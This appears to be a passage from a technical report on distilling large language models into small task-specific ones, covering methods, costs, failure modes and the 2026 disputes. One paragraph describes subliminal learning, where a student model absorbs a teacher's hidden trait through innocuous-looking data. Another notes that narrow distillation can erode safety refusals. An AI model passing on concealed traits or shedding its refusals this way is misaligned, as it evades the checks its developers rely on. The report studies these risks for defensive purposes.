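*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that, in a run of the same size with an 8-billion-parameter student, writing the examples took 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations and training the student took 2.9 × 10¹⁹. The first figure counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, but the teacher is a mixture of experts with about 37 billion active. Counting only those, writing the examples takes about one and a half times as much arithmetic as training on them.

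Reasoning also makes the student more expensive to run, so KordAI left it out of the training data for its translation model, *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B*. KordAI trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on about 8,000 Thai and English translation pairs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training on a stronger model's reasoning also does not make the student better at everything. The developer beyoru made *Kiwen 27B* by training Qwen3.8-27B on long reasoning texts from Kimi K3, and warns that the result is not a broadly stronger model.

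### Letting the student write

In all these methods, the student is trained on text the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

Suppose the student writes something the teacher never would once in every thousand tokens, on average. It will finish 92% of 80-token invoice answers without such an error, but only 14% of 2,000-token reasoning texts. After an error, the student is continuing text unlike its training data, so it is more likely to make another. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into.

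On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token in it.
3. The loss for each token is ln p − ln q, where p and q are again the student's and the teacher's probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with a high loss less likely and tokens with a negative loss more likely.

If the student outputs GBP in the currency example, the loss is ln 0.40 − ln 0.05, or 2.08. If it outputs EUR, the loss is −0.56. The teacher only processes the student's text as input, which costs less than generating text.

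Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student, Qwen3-4B, solved it as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the whole attempt, would not have shown where the mistake was.

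### Forward and reverse KL

The average loss in on-policy distillation is also a KL divergence, but with the models swapped:

forward KL = Σ q × ln(q / p)

reverse KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL uses the student's probabilities instead, so it penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

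The table compares the student from the currency example with another that almost always answers EUR.

| | EUR | USD | GBP | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Hesitant student | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Confident student | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Forward KL gives the hesitant student a lower loss, because the confident one assigns almost no probability to USD. Reverse KL gives the confident student a lower loss, because the hesitant one writes GBP 40% of the time. When a student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, reverse KL pushes it towards doing one acceptable thing consistently. This suits invoices, where the company wants one answer, but forward KL might be better for varied marketing copy.

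Training with reverse KL can only change how often the student writes things it already sometimes writes. Thinking Machines therefore trains the student on the teacher's text first, then switches to on-policy distillation.

### Results and cost

Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service called Tinker, tested the method on maths. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. This raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 to 60%. The team then compared ways to reach 70%.

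Continuing to train on the teacher's text would have taken a projected 2 million prompts, while on-policy distillation took about 77,000. If the teacher's answers already exist, as they did here, the on-policy method needs about a ninth of the computation. If the teacher has to write them first, the fraction falls to about a thirtieth.

In a report on its own 8-billion-parameter model, the Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. At $2 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning would cost $35,840 and distillation $3,600. But distillation needs a teacher that has already been trained, and reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond any existing teacher.

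In a more controlled experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled this teacher back into the starting model, which matched it in fewer than 10 steps. Counting the shorter texts and smaller batches, the team estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. Distillation is faster because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one score per attempt.

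These tests are small, since ten points on AIME 2024 is only three problems. But other developers have reached similar conclusions. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned this way from more than ten specialised teachers.

On-policy distillation also helps companies that serve several tasks from one base model by giving each task a small LoRA adapter. With such an adapter, Thinking Machines' student scored 13% lower than with full fine-tuning after training on the teacher's text, but only 6% lower after on-policy distillation.

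A larger teacher costs more to run but does not always produce a better student. Patiño and colleagues at Hugging Face distilled maths skills into two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one from a teacher with 30 billion parameters and the other from a teacher with 235 billion. The larger teacher scored almost ten points higher on AIME 2025, but both students gained more than 39 points and finished with similar scores.

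On-policy distillation can also teach a style of reasoning instead of a skill. LMSYS (2026) trained a teacher to solve maths problems with much shorter reasoning, then used it to teach a student, which was the same model before that training. The team chose this test because distilling maths ability barely changed the student. For a company that pays by the token or by the GPU-hour, shorter answers may be worth more than a slightly higher score.

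Thinking Machines used a similar approach to repair a model. The team trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixed with ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The team then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

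### Scoring the text in advance

In standard on-policy distillation, the teacher has to stay loaded throughout training because the student keeps changing and writing new text for the teacher to score. A teacher the size of Kimi K3 would occupy a whole server, even when quantised to 4 bits.

In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) have the teacher score the student's responses only once. The student first trains on the teacher's answers. It then writes one response to each prompt, and the teacher scores those responses. After that, the team can shut the teacher down and train the student on the stored responses and scores, recalculating only the student's own probabilities as it changes.

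This should not work perfectly, because the stored texts come from an earlier version of the student. Wu and colleagues prove that each update differs from the standard one by at most

G × σ × √χ²

where G limits how strongly a single token can move the parameters, σ measures how much the student and teacher disagree, and χ² measures how far the student has moved from the version that wrote the texts. At the start of training, χ² is zero and the two methods are identical. The team observed that the student moves only a little during this kind of training, so the difference stays small.

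With Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, training took 30 GPU-hours instead of 120: 10 for the student to write answers, 4 for the teacher to score them and 16 to train the student. At $2 an hour, that is $60 instead of $240. These figures exclude the earlier training on the teacher's answers. The student scored 69.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.5% for the standard method and 63.7% before this stage. The method also made it possible to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a single server with eight H100s, where the standard method ran out of memory.

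The same model should write the early examples and do the later scoring. When Wu and colleagues used QwQ-32B for the scoring after Qwen3-32B had written the examples, accuracy fell 6.8 points with stored scores and 3.7 points with the standard method. A company that has trained a student on one model's answers should therefore be cautious about changing teachers.

Another way to save time is to run the student's writing, the teacher's scoring and the training at the same time, though the training then always uses slightly old text. *AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) measured how old that text can get, using a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

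Reverse KL gave better results than forward KL on fresh text, but it got worse faster as the text aged and eventually fell behind. The teacher's stored scores cover only a few tokens at each position. Once the student has changed, it may favour tokens that have no stored score, and reverse KL depends on those tokens.

Kang and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost when a student trains on text it wrote many steps earlier. They stored scores for up to 64 tokens that the student might have written at each position, recalculated the student's probabilities during training, and corrected for the change since it wrote the text. Accuracy on AIME 2025 then fell by about 0.1 points each time the age of the text doubled, compared with 1.4 points under the usual reinforcement learning loss, which keeps the student's old probabilities. For text 64 training steps old, the total drop is less than one point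 with their method and more than eight with the usual loss.

The full system processed 1.6 to 3.8 times as many tokens per second as the standard method, with about the same accuracy. The test covered only maths and ran on one eight-GPU server.

### Teaching a model Lao

Invoice tasks need only short answers, so the simpler methods may be enough. Translation is also a narrow task, but it needs longer answers. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, from November 2026, describes a student model, Qwen3.8-27B, that answered in Thai when asked for Lao, a closely related language with its own script. After distillation, it reached 93% of the teacher's score on Lao translation.

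It also kept its Thai. This matters because a student could easily learn the opposite mistake and answer Thai requests in Lao.

The 93% is a share of the teacher's score, so if the teacher had scored 80 out of 100, the student would have scored about 74. Only a Lao speaker could decide whether that was good enough to publish. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it had a reason to choose a case that would turn out well. It published its code and costs, so other teams can repeat the run. They could also use an independent test such as *LaoBench* (2025), which has more than 17,000 items, including translation between Lao, Chinese and English.

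### Removing names from medical notes

Hospitals must remove names, dates and other identifying details from patient notes before researchers can use them. In *SHIELD*, a Stanford Medicine study, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) distilled this task from Gemini 2.5 Flash into DeBERTa v3, a model with only 184 million parameters that runs on an ordinary workstation.

The team refined a prompt on a small set of hand-labelled notes, then had Gemini label about 13,000 others. The student classifies each token as the start of an identifier, the continuation of one, or neither, and does not generate text. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives to Gemini's label. The team tested on 1,381 notes in which two people had checked every label and a senior colleague had settled disagreements.

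The student found 81% of identifiers, averaged over nine kinds, and Gemini found 90%. The student did worse on all nine, though the gap for web addresses could be chance because there were only 82 of them. The student found 94% of dates but only 55% of locations, and none of the four large models the team tested found more than 66% of locations.

Part of the gap comes from partial matches. The test counts an identifier as found only if the model marks at least 80% of its characters. The student found about 93% of the individual tokens in identifiers, and Gemini found about 94%, so the student often marked most of a name or address but missed the rest. Whether this is good enough depends on what remains visible, since half an address may still identify a patient.

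Posada and colleagues estimate that running Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 158 billion tokens of Stanford's notes would cost $694,000, mostly for 536 billion output tokens. This output estimate looks too high because it implies more than three output tokens for every token of the notes, or about 130 for each identifier in the test set, and the prompt asks only for the identifier and a confidence score. At 20 tokens per identifier, the total would be nearer $125,000. That is still far more than the cost of labels for the student, which would be under $20 for 13,000 notes of average length, even with the higher output estimate.

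### The bill

In most distillation projects, staff cost more than labels. Suppose the invoice company uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to teach an 8-billion-parameter model. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) lists the teacher at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The staff costs in the table use the rates Patel and colleagues assumed for cheques.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
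|---|---|---|
| Teacher tokens | 10,000 invoices, 1,500 tokens in and 80 out | $38 |
| Filtering | staff check 500 of the teacher's answers at $2 | $1,000 |
| Training | ten attempts of 1.6 GPU-hours at $2 | $32 |
| Evaluation | staff label 750 test invoices at $2 | $1,500 |
| Engineering | 50 hours at $150 | $7,500 |
| Total | | $10,070 |

The training time is based on six operations per parameter for each token, three passes through the examples and an H100 running at 40% of its listed speed. If the teacher wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each invoice, it would cost $100 more to run. An on-policy stage like the one in *Lightning OPD* would add about $60, and probably less for answers this short.

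Computing is less than 1% of the total cost. Distillation mainly saves the company from labelling the 10,000 invoices by hand. The company should still label the test invoices by hand, because if it tested the student against the teacher's answers, any mistakes the student copied from the teacher would count as correct.

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 0.38 cents per invoice, so the company recovers the $10,070 after about 2.7 million invoices, not counting the cost of running the student model.

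A company can avoid most of this bill by not training a model. *D-Skill* (2026) has a model compare how the teacher and the student handled the same tasks and write the lessons into a document, which the student reads before each new task. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as the student, writing the document for a set of spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28. Luna then got close to Terra's results at about an eighth of the cost per task. On those figures, the document pays for itself after about 130 tasks. The company also doesn't need a GPU, because Luna is a shared model.

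### How many examples a narrow task needs

Ng recommends a very different number of examples from Belcak and colleagues, and the numbers researchers used in 2025 and 2026 vary even more.

| Task | What learned it | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | written guide for GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | *D-Skill* |
| Choosing among written options | small open-weight model | 250 to 8,000 | Brom and Weigang |
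| Reading bank cheques | several small models | 2,998 | Patel and colleagues |
| Thai–English translation | adapter for an 8B model | about 8,000 | KordAI |
| Removing identities from notes | 184M model | about 13,000 | Posada and colleagues |
| Maths, on-policy stage | 4B and 8B models | 17,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| Tool calling | 350M model from 2022 | 187,542 | Jhandi and colleagues |
| Maths, training on teacher's text | 8B model | 400,000 | Thinking Machines |

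These are the numbers each team used, not the smallest that would have worked. Even so, tasks with short answers and a clear standard mostly took a few thousand examples, and long reasoning took far more. The very small model from 2022 also needed many, probably because it started with little ability.

On-policy distillation can get more out of each prompt, because the student writes a different answer each time and the teacher scores all of them. In one test, Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and it came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. The teacher was the same base model after reinforcement learning, so the student had little new to learn. Teaching a small model to process a company's invoices would probably take more than one example.

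The starting model also matters. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models that trained without ever having to state a country's capital. The researchers then added those facts at different points in training. To learn them at the last point, the models needed only 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens they would have needed at the beginning. When the researchers shuffled the capitals so that each country had the wrong one, the models needed 12 times as many tokens as for the true ones.

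A student model may also need more examples to learn a company's own rules when they conflict with its earlier training. It probably needs few examples to learn that the total on an invoice is the amount to pay, because it was trained on many invoices that work this way. If the company's accounts need the total without tax, the student has to unlearn the usual meaning, so the company should include many more examples of that field.

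## Where distillation for narrow tasks falls short

More training examples fix some of a student's mistakes but not all of them. A better teacher may not fix the rest, and can produce a worse model if the student is small.

### Teachers that are too strong

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict English text. They scored each model by its cross-entropy, the −ln p loss averaged over real text, so lower is better. When they improved the teacher and kept the student the same, the student got better at first, then levelled off and eventually got worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

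A stronger teacher can be harder for a small student to imitate. Suppose a weak teacher infers an invoice's currency from the supplier's country, which a small student can learn to do. A strong teacher might also weigh the tax rate, the language and the bank details. If the student is too small to combine these clues, the teacher's adjustments are effectively noise, and training is wasted on matching them. Busbridge and colleagues found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, in every case they tested.

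Their formula for the student's loss, slightly simplified, is

student's loss = teacher's loss + m × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

where N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Everything after the plus sign measures how badly the student copies the teacher, and the factor m grows as the teacher gets better. If a better teacher lowers its own loss by 0.10 but raises the copying error by 0.15, the student ends up 0.05 worse. A larger student, or one with more training data, has a smaller copying error and can benefit from a better teacher.

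Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training without a teacher matches or beats distillation once there is enough data. A company with a few thousand documents has far less than that. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these scaling laws describe models that learn language from scratch. The invoice company would instead start from a small model that is already trained.

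In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on teachers' solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared short with long reasoning from two 32-billion-parameter teachers, and solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 72-billion-parameter one. The table shows the average score on five maths tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

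| Student's parameters | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest students did better with short reasoning and a small teacher, while the largest did better with long reasoning and a large teacher. Li and colleagues address this by mixing long and short solutions. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on one long solution for every four short ones scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in maths had less trouble with long reasoning, so small students may struggle partly because they lack background knowledge.

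In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated these experiments and added the students' scores before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher it used. The students were already good at maths, so the original comparison mostly showed which teacher lowered their scores less.

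The team then chose 15 reasoning puzzles on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. In the comparison of large and small teachers, distillation helped on 11 of them. The smallest students often did better with the smaller teacher, but when one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students were better or about as good. Much of that advantage came from the larger number of correct answers that a more accurate teacher produces for training. Each puzzle had only about 100 test questions and the team ran most experiments once, so results for individual puzzles are uncertain.

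Other work confirms that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on maths solutions from each of eleven teachers. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1 on the tests, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on its solutions scored 29.6. Qwen3-8B scored only 82.5, but the same student scored 34.2 when trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions.

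Yang and colleagues propose a low-compute way to choose a teacher before training. For each token in a teacher's answer, they calculate the student's surprisal, −ln p, and the token's rank in the student's list of likely tokens. They divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals, and a lower ratio is better. For example, a token to which the student gives a 5% probability has a surprisal of 3.0, so the ratio is 0.67 if the token is the student's second choice and 4 if it is the twelfth. By this measure, good training text is made up of tokens that the student finds unlikely but still ranks among its top choices. The ratio predicted the ranking of teachers well, with an average correlation of 0.86, though only on maths.

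The capacity gap also affects on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own writing. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that a student with 0.5 billion parameters reached 40.8% on maths questions with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. A 14-billion-parameter student improved from 77.7% to 87.3% as the teacher's size increased from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their fitted formula, a larger teacher helps only until it is about the student's size.

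They also found that some students kept getting higher scores from the teacher after their accuracy on unseen questions had started to fall. A company should therefore test the student on hand-labelled documents several times during training and keep the version that does best on them.

*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, in which students learn from weaker teachers first and stronger ones later.

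Most of these experiments are about maths, which needs long reasoning. There is less evidence on tasks with short answers. *Targeted Distillation for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) found that larger teachers usually produced students that were better at judging the opinions in a text, but a 70-billion-parameter teacher did not always beat an 8-billion-parameter one.

### How much a smaller model loses

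In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) measured how shrinking a model affects its performance on one narrow task, sorting financial headlines into 35 categories. The NVIDIA team removed some of Qwen3-32B's layers and parts of others, then trained the smaller model on the original's labels and reasoning.

The student, at about 5 billion parameters or 16% of the original's size, scored an F1 of 0.776 against the original's labels. A full-size copy trained the same way scored 0.847, so shrinking the model lowered F1 by about 0.07. The rest of the gap to a perfect score came from the training itself and may not be a real loss, because the score measures agreement with the original, not whether the labels are right. The student reached 0.776 through four cuts with training after each one, while a single cut gave 0.713.

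General knowledge declined far more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score fell from 83.6 to about 27, and guessing would score 25. Cutting the model down caused most of the drop, since the full-size copy still scored about 82 after training. A company can avoid the cutting by starting with a model that was built small. *Targeted Distillation for Sentiment Analysis* reports no loss on MMLU from its training. A model that reads invoices needs little general knowledge unless staff start giving it other work.

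### Copying style without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested whether open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers, as many developers then believed. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of facts, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

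The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the student 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge easily missed the mistakes behind the confident wording.

The same study found that narrow imitation worked much better. On a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning and ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on general ChatGPT conversations lowered the model's score to 15, but fine-tuning on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions raised it to 27. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, because the fine-tuning data is tiny compared with the data used to pretrain the model.

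Gaps in a distilled model's knowledge matter more for a chatbot that answers questions about tax law than for a model that reads invoices, where the answers are on the page. The chatbot needs a better base model or a way to look up the law.

Results since then have been good for narrow decisions. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a commercial agent that has to record a decision for each case. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B on past decisions by the agent's original model, GPT-5.4 nano. The student matched 91.3% of the recorded decisions, more than GPT-5.4 nano did when it decided the same cases again. The student was also the most accurate when people checked the decisions without knowing which model had made each one. It cost about a seventh as much to run and was 2.5 times faster.

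A student can beat its teacher if some of the teacher's mistakes are random, because the student learns the teacher's usual answer. The result still depended on the student's size. A 4-billion-parameter student made decent decisions, but 12% of its output was malformed, which ruled it out for production.

Summaries are harder, because a student can match its teacher's style without matching its accuracy. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to summarise and label news articles, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher. The student took 0.8 seconds per article and the teacher took 39. The student closed 92% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher on writing summaries of the right length, but only 12% on keeping to the facts in the article. Other models judged the summaries, so these figures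 are less reliable than human checks, but the pattern resembles the one from 2023.

### Rare cases that an average hides

Suppose a company sorts 1,000 documents into invoices, credit notes and legal demands. The table shows how many each model gets right.

| Kind of document | Number | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 900 | 855 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Credit notes | 80 | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
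| Legal demands | 20 | 18 (90%) | 2 (10%) |
| All documents | 1,000 | 949 (94.9%) | 947 (94.7%) |

The two models look equally good overall, but the student misses 18 of the 20 legal demands, which may be the most expensive documents to ignore. Averaging the three percentages instead gives 93% for the teacher and 66% for the student. Ghita and colleagues used this type of average to score their headlines, so each of the 35 categories counted equally.

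One example is Chaganti's label for an article's urgency, which could be "breaking", "developing" or "evergreen". The student agreed with the judges on 72.4% of articles, but a program that always gave the most common label would have agreed on about 74%. The student missed the "breaking" articles. The teacher had given that label to only 1.6% of articles, so the 401 training examples contained about six.

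A teacher can also pass its uncertainty about rare cases on to the student. *SiNGER* (2025) found this in image models that identify plant and animal species in photographs. The teacher was least certain about rare species, and a student trained without a teacher sometimes did better on them.

Developers can also lose information about rare answers by storing only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. If the right token is not among them, the student gets no useful signal. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) proposes storing a random sample of tokens instead.

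The simplest remedy is to give rare categories more weight in training. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models to sort about 97,000 prompts into seven kinds of harmful request. They tested several parts of their method, and only rebalancing the categories made a decisive difference. If the teacher favours common categories, the developer can also correct its probabilities before the student learns from them, as in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025).

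The company also needs enough rare documents in its test set. If a student gets 18 of 20 legal demands right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%. Finding 200 legal demands means searching about 10,000 documents. A general model can do this for tens of dollars, and staff then check the ones it finds.

Weighting does not help with documents unlike any in the training data, such as the Indian-style cheques that Patel and colleagues' model misread. Chaganti's student had a milder version of this problem, tending to invent details on 22 articles that were only short excerpts. On these articles, students of the reasoning teacher scored 55 for accuracy, compared with 74 for students of a teacher that does not reason at length. Twenty-two articles are too few to be conclusive, but a company can reasonably send very short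 documents to the larger model.

### Faults that pass from teacher to student

A teacher's consistent mistakes do not average out in training the way its random ones do. A teacher that always reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April will teach the student to do the same, even on invoices from the United States, where that date means 4 March.

To catch such mistakes, Cruz Filho and colleagues used 6,361 test prompts whose labels did not come from the teacher. They also overrode the teacher where they knew the answer, such as when it labelled a prompt "safe" in data that consisted entirely of harmful requests. A company that already has correct answers can drop every example the teacher got wrong, as Kajitsuka and colleagues did.

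A student model can also inherit a trait from its teacher through training data that contains no visible mistake to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The numbers contained nothing about cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The researchers found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, when the teacher and the student shared the same base model.

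The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, full fine-tuning should avoid it. Many companies use LoRA because it is cheap, but most of them distil a large model into a smaller one with different parameters, so their teacher and student lack the shared base that the effect requires. The risk is greater when the teacher is a modified copy of the student, as in the LMSYS work on shorter reasoning.

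Distillation can strengthen or weaken a model's safety training. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they also copied how it declined requests. But a training set of ten thousand invoices contains no refusals, and training on it changes the same parameters that hold the model's earlier training. The model's refusals could therefore weaken, as instruction following did in Thinking Machines' model. Distilling from the original model, which repaired that loss, might also restore refusals.

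How much this matters depends on who can write to the model. An invoice reader that can output only four fields has few ways to do harm. A customer service chatbot needs testing with harmful requests after every round of training, and could also have a separate filter, such as one of Cruz Filho and colleagues' small classifiers. One of them checks a request in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The smallest text-generating one wrongly flagged 3.8% of 600 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher. The difference is about six prompts, so the two are roughly equal on this measure.

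### What providers show and allow

Closed providers usually return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, which limits what a student can learn. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on maths solutions from small and mid-sized models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On school word problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the models' reasoning. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, because the untrained model scored under 1% and was probably failing to give answers in the required form. On harder problems, reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries also helped, but less than full reasoning.

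Not being able to see the large model's reasoning matters little for tasks with short answers, such as reading an invoice. The provider's permission is a bigger issue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models, mainly to stop customers from building rivals. A private model that sorts one company's invoices does not compete with a chatbot, but a broadly worded clause could still cover it. The terms also differ between providers and can change, so the company should read those for the exact product it uses and get written permission if they are unclear.

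An open-weight teacher avoids the provider's terms, but it has its own licence, and so does the training data. Cruz Filho and colleagues split their prompts into 75,112 that are licensed for commercial use and 22,332 that are not. They trained one set of models on the first group and another on both, with the same teacher and settings, so that any difference in scores would show how much leaving out the second group affects performance.

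### The 2026 disputes

The public disputes over distillation concern general models and far more data than a narrow task needs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). That is more than 1,600 times the 10,000 labelled invoices in the distillation budget.

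In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba had not replied when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

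The US government joined the dispute on 8 September, when the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

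Not every Chinese developer took this route. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the American complaint covers fake accounts and broken terms of service as well as the technique itself. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found that testing a model directly for traces of a teacher is unreliable, and that investigators need a reference model. Providers' records can show who sent the requests, but not what they did with the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures do not measure how much distillation has contributed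 to Chinese AI as a whole.

### Tasks that distil well

A company can estimate whether distillation will help before paying for it. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest putting a few worked examples in the prompt and comparing the teacher's score with the student's before distillation. In their tests, distillation usually helped when the teacher was more than 30 points ahead, but it did not help reliably on three puzzles with a gap of 20 to 30 points. The tests used reasoning puzzles, so the threshold is only a rough guide for other work. If the small model already does nearly as well as the teacher, the company can use it as it is.

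The best tasks for distillation have short answers that staff can check, inputs that contain everything the model needs to find those answers, and at least a few hundred examples of every important category. Reading the total from an invoice meets all of these conditions.

Detecting invoice fraud meets almost none of the conditions that make a task suitable for distillation. Fraud is rare, the evidence is often outside the invoice, and the company may not learn for months whether an invoice was fraudulent. The teacher model's labels would often be guesses, and the student would be trained to reproduce them.

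## How much real work a small model can take over

Reading invoices suits a small model but detecting fraud does not, so the total saving from small models depends on how much work resembles reading invoices. Nobody has a full count of such work. The available evidence comes from records of which models people pay for, estimates of how many calls inside AI agents are easy, and tests of software that sorts requests by difficulty.

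### Usage on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied about 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, focusing on the year to November 2025. The team, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), could see each request's model, time and token count, but not its text.

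Developers kept releasing small open-weight models (under 15 billion total parameters), but these models' share of open-weight tokens fell as users moved to medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more) ones. The medium class hardly existed until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b joined it in 2025.

The study's limit of 15 billion parameters for small models is strict. Qwen 3.8 27B would count as medium, although it is arguably small by Belcak and colleagues' consumer-device definition. Some of the shift away from small models may therefore be from one model that runs on a consumer card to a better one that also does.

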